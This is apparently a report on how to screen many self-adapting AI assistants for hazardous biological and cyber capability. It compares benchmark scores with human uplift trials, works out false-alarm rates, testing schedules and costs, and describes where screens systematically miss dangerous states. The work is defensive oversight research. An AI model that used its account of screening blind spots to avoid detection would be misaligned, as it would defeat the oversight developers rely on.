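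This calculation also assumes that the full assessment is always right. Active Site's laboratory trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of novices' odds of success. If ten AI systems each doubled those odds, running a trial like this on each system would detect the effect in only three or four. A question set that flagged all ten would be correct every time, but the table would count six or seven of those flags as false alarms.

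When both tests give scores instead of verdicts, the tester can calculate the correlation between the scores, which is 1 if one follows the other perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. This uses more of the information than comparing verdicts does, and the tester doesn't need to choose a cut-off first.

### How many systems have had both tests

In biology, the studies listed by Vaccaro and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues, plus a few newer trials, cover about a dozen named models tested with human volunteers. Most of these studies were very small. Only four report 50 or more participants: a study of GPT-4 that OpenAI ran in 2024, Active Site's trial, Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study, and Amazon's. Active Site and Zhang and colleagues let people use several models at once, so only two models have results of their own from a study that large.

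Anthropic has the longest series of small trials. The figures below are uplift ratios (U).

| Model | Planning how to acquire a weapon | Reconstructing a virus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.1, then 1.5 | 1.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 1.97 |

Sonnet 3.7 scored 2.1 in one study and 1.5 in the next on the same kind of task, so even a perfect benchmark could not have predicted both results. The difference may be due to chance, since the second study had only eight to ten people per group, but it is larger than most of the gaps between models.

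*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares these trials with benchmark results. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the listed benchmark score rose from about 35% to 38%, and uplift on the virus task also rose. But Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors. The paper concludes that models help a lot with information, but that their help with a complete operation is small, uncertain and doesn't rise steadily from one model to the next.

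In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, novices who planned a virus reconstruction with the model Kimi K3 scored 6.6 on average, while those who used an early version of Beam scored 0.4. The difference was not statistically significant, so it can't firmly establish which model is more dangerous.

There is more data for cybersecurity. AISI has published results on both short tasks and The Last Ones for at least a dozen models. But these results only compare a cheap automated test with a more expensive one, not with red-teaming or a human study. Only two cyber studies report 50 or more human participants, one by the research organisation RAND and one by Meta with 62 of its own volunteers.

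### Benchmarks and the laboratory disagree

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But in Active Site's trial that summer, novices who could use o3 and other leading models completed the core tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet.

Computer-based studies found much larger gains. Zhang and colleagues estimated that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, AI raised novices' scores from 10.4% to 41.3%.

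Differences between the models explain little of this gap, because participants in both studies could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Safety classifiers are also an unlikely cause, because the models in the laboratory trial ran without them.

Low statistical power explains more of the difference, because the trial was too small to tell a modest gain from none. But Zhang and colleagues found a 4.16-fold rise in the odds of success on the computer, and the same rise in the laboratory would have taken the success rate from 6.6% to about 23%. The trial's 95% interval extends only to about 17%, so the laboratory gain was probably smaller than the computer one, not just harder to detect.

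Novices used the models poorly. In the computer-based study, people with AI scored 25% on molecular biology questions, while the best model alone scored 49% on the same questions. Poor use explains much of the gap between a model's score and what a beginner achieves with it, but it doesn't explain why the two studies differ, because both recruited novices. In the laboratory study, Hong and colleagues found that use ranged from almost no text to 1.4 million tokens per person, and that people who used the models more were not measurably better at growing cells. All participants had received four hours of training in using AI, which may not have been enough.

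The most popular explanation is that laboratory work needs hands-on skill that text can't teach. This has some support, since both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. People in the AI group also found the models less helpful in week eight than in week two.

The results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation very well. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which takes careful handling. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without it. The models did worse on assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. A computer test can measure how well a model chooses DNA fragments and reagents. For the contract laboratory's assistant, such a test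 may predict real help better than another set of troubleshooting questions.

Another reason for the disagreement is that the computer-based study used benchmarks as its tasks. If a model scores well on the Virology Capabilities Test, people who consult it should do better on the same test. Such an improvement confirms that novices can pass on some of a model's knowledge, but it doesn't independently check whether the test measures danger. In one exercise where every participant received the key scientific paper, people without AI scored 58% and people with it scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants who had the paper didn't need to search for information, which may be where AI had helped most. Refusals and an error in the instructions make that result less reliable.

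The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* advises against directly comparing uplift figures from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. It recommends measuring five things separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical work, and recovering from failure. Separate measurements would also help validate cheap tests, since scores on a question set might predict the first three well but the last two poorly.

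The benchmark flagged o3, but the trial was inconclusive about whether it posed a danger, so o3 has no clear place in the agreement table.

### Amazon's four domains

Amazon's study of attack planning is the only public study detailed enough to fill in such a table, because it reports both an automated signal and a confirmed result for the same model on four kinds of weapon.

The signal detects whether the model gave technical instructions. Gupta and colleagues made two keyword lists, one with instructional words such as "procedure" and "steps", and one with scientific words such as "gram" and "kelvin". A conversation counts as instruction if one of the model's responses contains a word from each list. The signal is positive for a domain if more than 70% of the plans made with the model involved at least one such conversation.

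| Domain | Plans with instruction | Signal | Confirmed material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 97.8% | Positive | No |
| Biological | 96.0% | Positive | No |
| Radiological | 96.0% | Positive | Yes |
| Nuclear | 97.0% | Positive | No |

The signal flagged all four cases, but only one was dangerous. Its sensitivity was therefore 100% (1 of 1) and its specificity 0% (0 of 3).

Four cases are very little evidence of how accurate the signal is. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 2.5% to 100%, and the interval for specificity runs from 0% to 71%. A signal that caught only one dangerous case in ten would have a one in ten chance of catching the single dangerous case here. The cases also aren't independent, because they all come from one model.

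A higher cut-off would not have helped. The radiological domain, the only one with confirmed uplift, tied for the lowest percentage, so any cut-off high enough to avoid flagging the chemical and nuclear domains would have missed it too. This suggests that the signal is too easy to trigger, since almost any long conversation about chemistry with a model that does not refuse will include "steps" and "gram".

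Experts' ratings of the model's instruction separated the domains a little better. The experts rated it equal to an expert's in 68% of radiological plans and 69% of chemical ones, but in 26% of nuclear and 19% of biological ones. A cut-off of 50% would have caught the dangerous case with one false alarm instead of three. However, that cut-off was chosen after seeing the results, and the ratings required experts.

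The automated signal was not cheap in this study, because Amazon computed it from the volunteers' conversations. A programme could use conversations with simulated novices instead, but it would first have to show that those conversations give similar results.

### Short cyber tasks and long exercises

When different models are compared, their ranking on short cyber tasks predicts their ranking on long exercises fairly well. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level short tasks and also went furthest in The Last Ones, a 32-step exercise, completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

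The prediction is less accurate for models that different developers trained in different ways. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models with older closed ones on 70 short tasks and on The Last Ones.

| Model | Comparable model on short tasks | Comparable model on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
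| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

In both cases the short tasks made the open model look stronger than the long exercise did. AISI considers the long exercises weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. It also can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked cyber skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. The second possibility matters for adapted states because a security firm's saved scripts could easily raise an assistant's score on short tasks without improving its planning. A screen based on short tasks would then raise a false alarm.

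Mythos Preview is the closest public case to two states of one model. Its later version completed The Last Ones twice as often as the earlier one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed, in three of ten attempts. If the earlier version also had ten attempts, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Together, the two results are moderate evidence that the later version was stronger.

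Short tasks would have been a poor way to find this out, because the later version solved all six of AISI's longest ones every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the limit that low because success rates are otherwise too high to measure how long a task the models can handle. The Last Ones may soon become too easy as well. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the whole exercise on average, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

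Testers could also validate short attempts at an exercise against longer attempts at the same exercise. AISI is developing methods to predict what a model can achieve with a large token budget from runs with a small one, though it lists whether this is possible as an open question. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a relationship measured on last year's models would probably underestimate how well this year's models perform with a large budget.

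### When the human study is the weaker test

In cybersecurity, a human study can be a poor standard for judging cheaper tests. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND trial in which 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, half of them with AI models from 2025. Most of the gains from AI were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for more technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Half of the people with AI also ran into refusals.

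The same researchers then gave the challenges to AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report that the agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The person supervising the agents needed no real knowledge of hacking and mostly dealt with stuck processes.

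These results aren't directly comparable with the trial's, because both the models and the software were newer. But they show how quickly a full assessment can go out of date. A programme that had used the trial to validate its cheap tests in January 2026 would have concluded that high scores on cyber tasks were usually false alarms. By April that conclusion was dangerously wrong. When a system can carry out an attack by itself, a long agent task is probably a better standard than a study of people asking a chatbot for advice.

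Where paired data are missing, some researchers use judgement instead. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) asked security experts to estimate how scores on two cyber benchmarks translate into the chance that each part of an attack succeeds. It also experimented with using language models to make estimates for more scenarios. Planners can start from such estimates but can't use them to validate a test, since the experts may share the assumptions of the test's writers.

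### Scores that follow general ability

Models that are better at most things also tend to be better at answering questions about viruses. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an analysis of many safety benchmarks that found scores often rise with general ability. Righetti similarly notes in the METR article on Active Site's trial that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across fields.

A shared correlation with general ability can make a cheap test look better than it is. Suppose a virology quiz and a full assessment each have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability and are otherwise unrelated. Across models, their correlation with each other would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Someone validating the quiz on released models would conclude that it predicts hazardous capability well.

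Among 1,000 assistants built on one model, with the same general ability, quiz scores in this example would have zero correlation with full assessment results. The laboratory's notes might make its assistant much more helpful to a novice, but the quiz would not detect the difference.

The example is extreme, because a virology quiz surely measures some knowledge of viruses as well. Researchers can check how much by also giving every system in the validation study a general test. If the quiz still predicts the full result among systems with similar general scores, it measures something specific that the general test doesn't. If it no longer predicts the result, the programme could use only the general test and save the cost of the quiz.

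### Why agreement shrinks among similar states

Even if a cheap test measures the right thing, it will agree less with the full assessment when the systems being tested are similar to each other. Statisticians call this range restriction. Height predicts success at basketball quite well among all adults, but much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall.

Let r be the correlation across different models. Let u be the spread of cheap-test scores among the assistants divided by their spread among models, with both measured as standard deviations. The correlation among the assistants is then:

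**r′ = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)**

If scores on a virology test have a standard deviation of 15 points across models and 3 points across assistants, u is 0.2. With r = 0.9, the numerator is 0.18 and the denominator is √(1 − 0.81 + 0.81 × 0.04) = √0.2224 ≈ 0.47. The correlation among the assistants is 0.18 ÷ 0.47, or about 0.38.

Across models, the cheap test accounts for 81% of the variance in the full result, and factors it doesn't measure account for the other 19%. Among the assistants, the explained variance is one twenty-fifth as large, while the unexplained variance is the same, so the test accounts for only about 15% of their total variance.

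To see what this does to a screen, suppose that ten of the 1,000 assistants are dangerous, and that the experts can assess the 100 with the highest scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the number of dangerous assistants among those 100 would be:

| Correlation with the full assessment | Dangerous assistants caught (of 10) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.38 | 3.9 |
| 0.25 | 2.6 |
| 0 (choosing at random) | 1.0 |

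A developer that validated its test on released models would expect to catch all ten and would actually catch about four.

The formula is correct only if one extra point on the cheap test predicts the same difference in the full assessment for an assistant as for a new model, and if the unexplained variance is equally large. Either condition could fail. Assistants built on one model share its habits, such as how readily it explains things to beginners, so some of the test's error across models may be the same for all of them. If that removed half the unexplained variance, the correlation would be about 0.50 instead of 0.38. But stored notes could help a user without raising the assistant's test score, which would lower the correlation. Only a study of adapted states can show which effect is larger.

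### Ruling danger out

Researchers disagree about how much benchmarks are worth. One view is that they are useful for ruling danger out. If a model can't answer questions that any virologist could, it is unlikely to guide a beginner through harder work. Righetti writes that AI companies could rely on this argument until models began to beat experts on most of these tests. To make benchmarks more informative, Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression on past trials that predicts a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores:

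**U = β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + … + βₙ × BMₙ**

Each BM is a score on one benchmark, and each β is the weight on that score, estimated from past trials. Developers would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift was too high. Today, with about a dozen models and such noisy trials, nobody could reliably estimate more than one or two of these weights.

The opposing view is that a benchmark score is poor evidence of real risk. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, argues that a score describes performance under specific conditions, and that any broader claim needs its own evidence. For example, picking the capital of Laos from four options is easier than naming it, and a model that finds errors planted in a published protocol may be unable to help a user whose experiment has failed. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, introduces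 a review of the gap between what these tests measure and an estimate of real risk. *BioTIER* (2026) also describes a gap between the knowledge models show on benchmarks and what people achieve in a laboratory.

The two views mostly concern different results. The sceptics' examples show that a high score doesn't establish danger, which Righetti would accept. Testers use low scores to rule danger out, and the published pairs contain no clear case of a model that scored badly and then helped people a lot. This is encouraging, but it is weak support for relying on low scores because few low-scoring models have had a large trial.

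Ruling out danger in adapted states is harder than either side's argument suggests. The assistants' base state already beats experts, so a tester can only look for a change, and an unchanged score doesn't rule out a change in danger. In the earlier example, one saved procedure hardly changed the laboratory assistant's virology score but greatly improved its success on a long task. A question set can support the conclusion that an assistant hasn't become broadly more knowledgeable, but a programme also needs a test close to the assistant's own work to conclude that it hasn't become more dangerous.

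### A study of 40 adapted states

The missing evidence is results from both cheap tests and full assessments on the same set of adapted states. A developer could produce it in a few months by building about 40 deliberately varied states on one model and running both kinds of test on each.

Some states would have a quarter, half or all of the laboratory's notes. Others would have saved procedures, new tools or weight add-ons. A few should have long, confident notes that are wrong, to check whether a cheap test gives them high scores. Everything should concern harmless organisms and materials, so that the study doesn't create the dangerous systems it is meant to detect. A state would count as "dangerous" if it raises people's performance on the harmless task by more than an amount the researchers have fixed in advance, such as half a standard deviation.

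Every state takes the cheap tests. Two experts then probe it for 20 hours each, without knowing its scores, and 63 volunteers use it for an eight-hour computer task. Another 63 volunteers use the base state, and all 40 comparisons share that group. Five of the states, chosen to cover the full range of results, also go into a laboratory trial. With the prices worked out earlier for each kind of test, and an assumed $1,000 per state for several cheap tests, the costs are:

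| Part of the study | Cost |
|---|---|
| Cheap tests on 40 states | $40,000 |
| Expert probing, 40 hours per state | $240,000 |
| Computer task, 41 groups of 63 people | $1.0 million |
| Laboratory trial of five states | $3.6 million |
| **Total** | **$4.9 million** |

Designing and staffing the computer task would also cost some money. Without the laboratory trial, the study costs about $1.3 million, roughly as much as four rounds of a $300 screening test on all 1,000 assistants. Skipping the study would save that money but risk spending more over the years on a screen that doesn't work.

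Forty states are enough to answer the main question, because a useful test would be easy to distinguish from a nearly useless one. A correlation of 0.38 would have a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.62, and a correlation of 0.9 would have one of about 0.82 to 0.95. The estimate of sensitivity would be less precise. If 20 of the states were dangerous and the test caught 18, the interval would run from 68% to 99%.

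A cut-off that researchers choose and check on the same states will look better than it is. They should choose it using half the states and check it on the other half, although this makes the intervals wider.

The results also need adjusting before a programme applies them to its real assistants. The researchers made the 40 states differ more from each other than ordinary assistants do, so the correlation between the test and the full assessment will be too high. The range restriction formula corrects for this. The proportion of dangerous states also differs, which changes how many of the test's flags are correct. If the test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and half the states in the study are dangerous, then 90% of its flags are correct. Among 1,000 assistants of which ten are dangerous, it would flag nine dangerous ones and 99 harmless ones, so only 8% of its flags would be correct.

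Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a substitute task if uplift on it correlates with uplift on the task of concern at 0.25 or higher. That is a sensible minimum for research but too low for screening. In the example with 1,000 assistants, a test with that correlation caught fewer than three of the ten dangerous ones.

Cybersecurity is the cheaper place to start. AISI paid about $85 for a 100-million-token run of The Last Ones on Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, running the exercise 20 times on each of 40 states would cost about $68,000. A developer could find out how well short tasks predict its own adapted states' results on long exercises for little more than the price of one thorough expert exercise. It would need an exercise that its current model doesn't already complete every time.

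### Recalibrating when the model changes

A validated cut-off applies to one base model, one version of the cheap test and one kind of agent software. When the developer moves its assistants to a new model, the same gain in score may indicate a larger or smaller gain in hazardous capability than before.

Repeating the whole study each time would be too slow. The researchers can keep the notes, skills and tools from ten of the original states, load them onto the new model and give the ten states both tests again, but they have to retrain any weight add-ons. Retesting costs about $350,000, including a new base group but no laboratory trial. The researchers use the old results to predict each state's full assessment result from its cheap test score. If the predictions are wrong in the same direction for most of the ten, the old relationship between the two tests no longer holds and the programme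 needs a new study. Ten states are enough to reliably detect an average error about as large as the usual scatter of individual results, but not a much smaller one.

Recalibrating the screen using only the full assessments that the programme already carries out leaves out the dangerous assistants that the screen missed, because experts normally see only the ones it flagged. Suppose the screen flags 50 of 1,000 assistants, and experts find that eight of those are dangerous. They also assess 50 of the other 950, chosen at random, and find none. At 95% confidence, up to 5.8% of the unflagged assistants, or about 55, could still be dangerous, so the screen's sensitivity could be anywhere from 13% to 100%.

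Planted states give a better check for less money. In every round, the programme mixes the real assistants with a few states from the study, whose full results it already knows. If the screen stops flagging the planted states it should flag, something has gone wrong with the test, the software or the access to the model. This costs about as much as screening a few extra assistants. Planted states can't reveal new kinds of danger, because they contain only what the researchers thought to put in them, so experts should still spend some of their time on assistants that no test has flagged.

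## Setting the testing schedule and working out its budget

A developer with a validated screening test still has to decide how often to test, how many flagged assistants its experts will examine, and how much money to set aside. These decisions affect one another. For example, testing more often finds dangerous assistants sooner but also produces more false alarms for the experts to clear.

### Screening every state and following up a few

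If a programme screens every state and sends the flagged ones to experts, one round costs:

**cost per state = screening price + share escalated × price of follow-up**

**share escalated = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)**

Here p is the share of states that are dangerous. In the second formula, the first term counts the dangerous states that the screen flags, and the second counts the false alarms.

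Suppose 1% of the 1,000 assistants are dangerous, the screen costs $100 per state, and each follow-up takes 200 expert hours at $150 an hour, or $30,000. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the screen flags on average 9 of the 10 dangerous assistants and 49.5 of the 990 harmless ones. The experts then examine 58.5 assistants, and the round costs 1,000 × ($100 + 0.0585 × $30,000), or about $1.86 million. Sending every assistant to the experts would cost $30 million, but screening first means the programme misses one in ten dangerous assistants.

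If the specificity were 99%, the screen would flag only 18.9 assistants and the round would cost about $0.67 million. False alarms account for $1.49 million of the $1.86 million in the first case, so the budget hardly depends on how many assistants are dangerous. Even if none were, the round would cost $1.6 million.

Each additional percentage point of specificity saves 9.9 expert exercises, or about $297 for every assistant screened. A developer should therefore be willing to pay nearly $400 instead of $100 for a screen if the extra money raises its specificity by one point without lowering its sensitivity.

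A screen that costs $100 is probably too cheap to be good enough. Five passes of the virology questions cost $277, and 15 runs of a long task related to the assistant's work cost about $320, so $600 is more realistic. The 200 hours are halfway between the low and high estimates for expert red-teaming. With the $600 screen and a sensitivity of 90%, a round costs:

| Expert hours per escalated state | Cost at 95% specificity | Cost at 99% specificity |
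|---|---|---|
| 40 | $0.95 million | $0.71 million |
| 200 | $2.36 million | $1.17 million |
| 360 | $3.76 million | $1.62 million |

The accuracy figures are less certain than the prices. If the screen's correlation with a full assessment is only 0.38 among similar assistants, flagging the top 100 would catch about four of the ten dangerous ones. Fully assessing those 100 at 200 hours each would cost $3.6 million.

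### How many experts the programme needs

At 95% specificity, the experts work 11,700 hours per round. If each person works 480 hours a quarter (12 weeks of 40 hours), quarterly rounds need about 24 full-time experts. At 99% specificity, they need about 8. Examining every assistant would take more than 400 experts.

A team of eight is small for covering three fields. If each exercise needs two specialists in the same field, a team with three biologists, three security specialists and two chemists can't run any chemistry exercises after one chemist leaves.

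The workload also varies by chance. The number of false alarms has a standard deviation of about 7, so roughly one round in 40 brings more than 72 escalations, which is enough work for 30 people. A team of exactly 24 would fall behind in about half of the rounds. The developer can hire a few more people than the average requires, or let assistants with lower scores wait. While those assistants wait, the developer can restore them to an earlier copy or block them from helping with the subject being tested.

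### Agent tasks as a middle stage

A programme can reduce the experts' work by giving the flagged assistants a set of agent tasks first. Only those that the agent tasks also flag go on to the experts:

**cost per state = c₁ + e₁ × c₂ + e₂ × c₃**

**e₂ = p × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)**

The screen, the agent tasks and the expert exercise have prices c₁, c₂ and c₃. The screen flags a share e₁ of all states, and the screen and the agent tasks both flag a share e₂ of all states. The screen has sensitivity Se₁ and specificity Sp₁, and the agent tasks have sensitivity Se₂ and specificity Sp₂.

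Suppose the agent tasks cost $2,000 per assistant, enough for about 12 runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. This is also near the top of the range for public agent tests. In the list of prices in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, one pass through such a test costs between 12 cents and $2,829. If the tasks have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, the example with the $100 screen changes as follows:

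| | Screen, then experts | Screen, agent tasks, then experts |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants that experts examine | 58.5 | 18 |
| Expert hours | 11,700 | 3,600 |
| Cost of the round | $1.86 million | $0.76 million |
| Dangerous assistants found (of 10) | 9.0 | 8.1 |

The agent tasks save $1.1 million but miss another 0.9 dangerous assistants on average. To weigh the savings against the misses, the developer needs to estimate the harm a missed assistant could do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. If a missed assistant has a 1% chance of contributing to $1 billion of damage, its expected harm is $10 million. The extra misses then add $9 million of expected harm, which exceeds the $1.1 million saved, so the savings alone don't justify the middle stage.

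A shortage of experts can justify the agent tasks. With only eight experts, the programme can examine about 19 assistants per round. Without agent tasks, it would have to raise the screen's cut-off until only 19 were flagged. In the earlier example with bell-shaped scores, that cut-off catches about 7.7 of the ten dangerous assistants. The agent tasks raise this to 8.1 for $117,000, which is cheap if a miss costs $10 million.

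### When both tests make the same mistakes

Multiplying the error rates is correct only if the two tests make errors for unrelated reasons. If the agent tasks also flag every harmless assistant that the screen wrongly flagged, the experts still have to clear all 49.5 false alarms. The round then costs about $1.95 million, more than it would without the agent tasks. If the agent tasks flag half of those assistants instead of a fifth, the round costs about $1.2 million.

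Both tests could plausibly give false alarms at the same time. The laboratory's notes might make its assistant better at ordinary biology, which would raise its score on both tests without making it much more useful for building a weapon. Faulty tasks can also produce meaningless passes. According to the same history of evaluation costs, an agent that does nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench.

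A developer should therefore measure the specificity of the agent tasks on harmless states that the screen has already flagged. In a study with 20 harmless states, a screen with 95% specificity would flag only one, so the researchers would need to build more harmless states that the screen flags, for example by adding notes on safe laboratory work that closely match the quiz questions.

Shared misses, where both tests would miss the same dangerous assistant, do less damage in this design. An assistant that the first test misses never reaches the agent tasks, so it makes no difference that they would have missed it too. Shared misses become a problem when the tester relies on a later test to catch what an earlier one missed, as in repeated rounds.

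### Mistakes that return every round

If a screen's misses are due to chance, repeating it finds almost everything. A screen that catches 90% of dangerous assistants in one round would catch 99% after two rounds and 99.99% after four. But some misses happen because the screen contains nothing related to what the assistant has learned, and those recur every time. The share found after k rounds is:

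**share found = (1 − b) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)**

Here b is the share of dangerous states that the screen can never detect, and s is its chance of flagging each of the others in one round. If b is 8% and s is 97.8%, the screen again finds 90% in the first round. It finds 92% after two rounds, and more rounds don't raise that figure. For a screen that finds only 39% at first, b might be 50% and s 78%, in which case half of the dangerous assistants would stay in use however often the developer tested them.

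The developer can't distinguish these cases from one round, but can by screening the same planted states in several rounds. If the screen misses different states each time, the cause is probably chance. If it always misses the same ones, the developer needs a different test.

Experts who examine a few unflagged assistants at random are unlikely to find a particular one that the screen missed. If they pick five per quarter from about 940, their chance of reaching it is about 2% a year. Alternating between two screens works better. If the second screen can detect half of what the first can't, the limit in the first example rises from 92% to 96%. The base state has to take both screens too.

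Software faults can also recur from one test to the next. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs, about 40% of runs on two of the task sets had errors in the test environment. If a fault prevents an assistant's notes from loading in March, June and September, all three tests measure the base state and miss any hazardous capability the notes add. Before scoring anything, a script should query each frozen copy for a fact that appears only in its notes, to confirm that the notes loaded.

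Repeated false alarms are less serious because the experts can reuse their earlier work. If false alarms were independent, four rounds would send the experts 198 harmless cases each year, which would take 39,600 hours to assess. If the same 49.5 assistants were flagged in every round, and each repeat took 60% of the original hours, the total would fall to about 27,700 hours. The 60% comes from the estimate that experts who have already assessed the base state need 24 hours for an assistant instead of 40.

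### How often each test can run

A result is useful for deciding about an assistant only if it arrives before the assistant has changed much. If an assistant can become dangerous at any time between two tests, then:

**average delay = interval ÷ 2 + time to get the result**

| Test | Time to get the result | Suitable interval | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | 1 day | Weekly | 4.5 days |
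| Agent tasks on all assistants | 1 week | Quarterly | 7.5 weeks |
| Expert red-teaming | 1 to 3 weeks | Quarterly | 7.5 to 9.5 weeks |
| Laboratory uplift trial | 8 weeks, plus analysis | Half-yearly | At least 21 weeks |

The laboratory's assistant stored 50,000 tokens of notes in its first six months, or about 1,900 a week. If the developer treats 10,000 new tokens as a material change, the assistant changes materially about every five weeks. A three-week expert exercise would finish before the next material change, but an eight-week trial wouldn't. Token counts are a crude measure, since one short procedure may matter more than hundreds of pages of invoices. New skills, tools or weights should therefore trigger a test however few tokens they add.

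For the same reason, quarterly testing is too infrequent for the laboratory's assistant and too frequent for one that has learned almost nothing new. Testing each assistant when it changes is a better use of the money. Running five passes of the virology questions on all 1,000 assistants every week would cost $14.4 million a year. If only 100 assistants change materially in a typical week, testing only those would cost $1.4 million a year.

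Frequent testing also needs a stricter cut-off. At 95% specificity, weekly tests of all 1,000 assistants would send about 2,600 harmless cases to the experts each year, compared with 198 for quarterly tests. To keep the number at 198, the weekly test needs a specificity of 99.6%, which lowers its sensitivity to about 63% per round in the bell-curve example. The next week's test may catch an assistant that was missed by chance, so a strict weekly test can still find large changes quickly.

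A developer can also make a slow result useful by stopping the assistant from saving new memories until the experts finish, so that the result applies to the assistant the customer is using. Three weeks without new memories is tolerable for the few assistants under expert examination, but eight weeks may be too long for a customer who bought an assistant that learns.

Shorter intervals can lower the quality of a full assessment. Anthropic originally had to repeat its evaluations every three months. In October 2024, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), one set finished three days late because the teams were still improving how they drew out the model's abilities. The company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This is one company's account of its own missed deadline, and automated tests are easier to run now, but the episode supports running quick tests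 between full assessments instead of attempting a full assessment every quarter.

The developer also needs time to act on a result. It can restore one assistant to an earlier copy almost immediately. But if a trial finds that the base state is too helpful, all 1,000 assistants need stronger safeguards. In the METR article on Active Site's trial, Righetti estimates that recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to build. He argues that developers should have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they need them. If the developer starts building them only after the trial, those months add to the 21-week delay.

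### A year's budget for 1,000 assistants

Uplift trials are too slow to guide decisions about a particular assistant, so their main use is to check whether the cheaper tests still predict real help. The developer can plan two a year, whatever its screen finds, and treat them as a fixed cost. The budget below covers these trials and four rounds of the three-stage design, using the $600 screen. In each round, experts also examine five randomly chosen unflagged assistants.

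| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Screening 1,000 assistants four times | $2.40 million |
| Agent tasks for 234 flagged assistants | $0.47 million |
| Experts' examination of 72 escalated and 20 random assistants | $2.76 million |
| New virology questions, replaced every six months | $0.80 million |
| Recalibrating the screen for two new base models | $0.70 million |
| Two pooled laboratory trials, each with five assistants | $7.20 million |
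| **Total** | **$14.33 million** |

This comes to about $14,300 per assistant. Having experts spend 200 hours on every assistant each quarter would cost $120 million. The programme needs about ten full-time experts, not counting the staff of the laboratory trials.

The total leaves out the construction of new cyber exercises and the one-off study that validates the screen, which costs $1.3 million without a laboratory trial and $4.9 million with one. The figure for experts is probably too low, because the $600 screen already includes a long task and the agent tasks may therefore repeat some of its false alarms. If the agent tasks clear only half of the screen's false alarms, the experts cost another $1.8 million a year.

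The laboratory trials take up half the budget, although each trial can reliably detect only a gain of about 15 percentage points. This is hard for one developer to justify. If four developers split the cost of the trials equally, each pays $1.8 million for them and its total budget falls to $8.9 million, but each can enter only two or three assistants a year.

The programme costs less per assistant as it grows. With 10,000 assistants, the same design would cost about $60 million, or $6,000 per assistant. It would also need 77 experts, and finding them may be harder than finding the money.

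### What current rules require

Developers already use staged testing, but their rules apply to models and deployments rather than to copies that learn separately. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes "scalable evaluations", which are automated, from "deep dives", which can include expert red-teaming and laboratory studies. OpenAI runs the automated tests on every covered model before deployment. If the model's scores stay below preset levels, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may decide that no more work is needed. The group can also order a deep dive. OpenAI says the automated tests help it keep up with more frequent model improvements, some of which don't need major new training.

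The framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would develop the framework further. On September 1, it was still using the framework to classify Astra's cyber ability as Critical.

OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision, meaning that most flags are correct, as well as high sensitivity. High precision is difficult to achieve when dangerous states are rare. In the example with 95% specificity, only 9 of the 58.5 flags are correct, a precision of 15%. Even at 99% specificity, precision is 48%. A test that is precise enough for new models, many of which are near a threshold, could still raise mostly false alarms when used on the assistants.

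OpenAI's framework covers new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include enabling fine-tuning, adding significant features, and incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in ability. Launching a memory feature could qualify. It is less clear whether the notes an assistant has accumulated six months later would count as an update if OpenAI has deployed nothing new.

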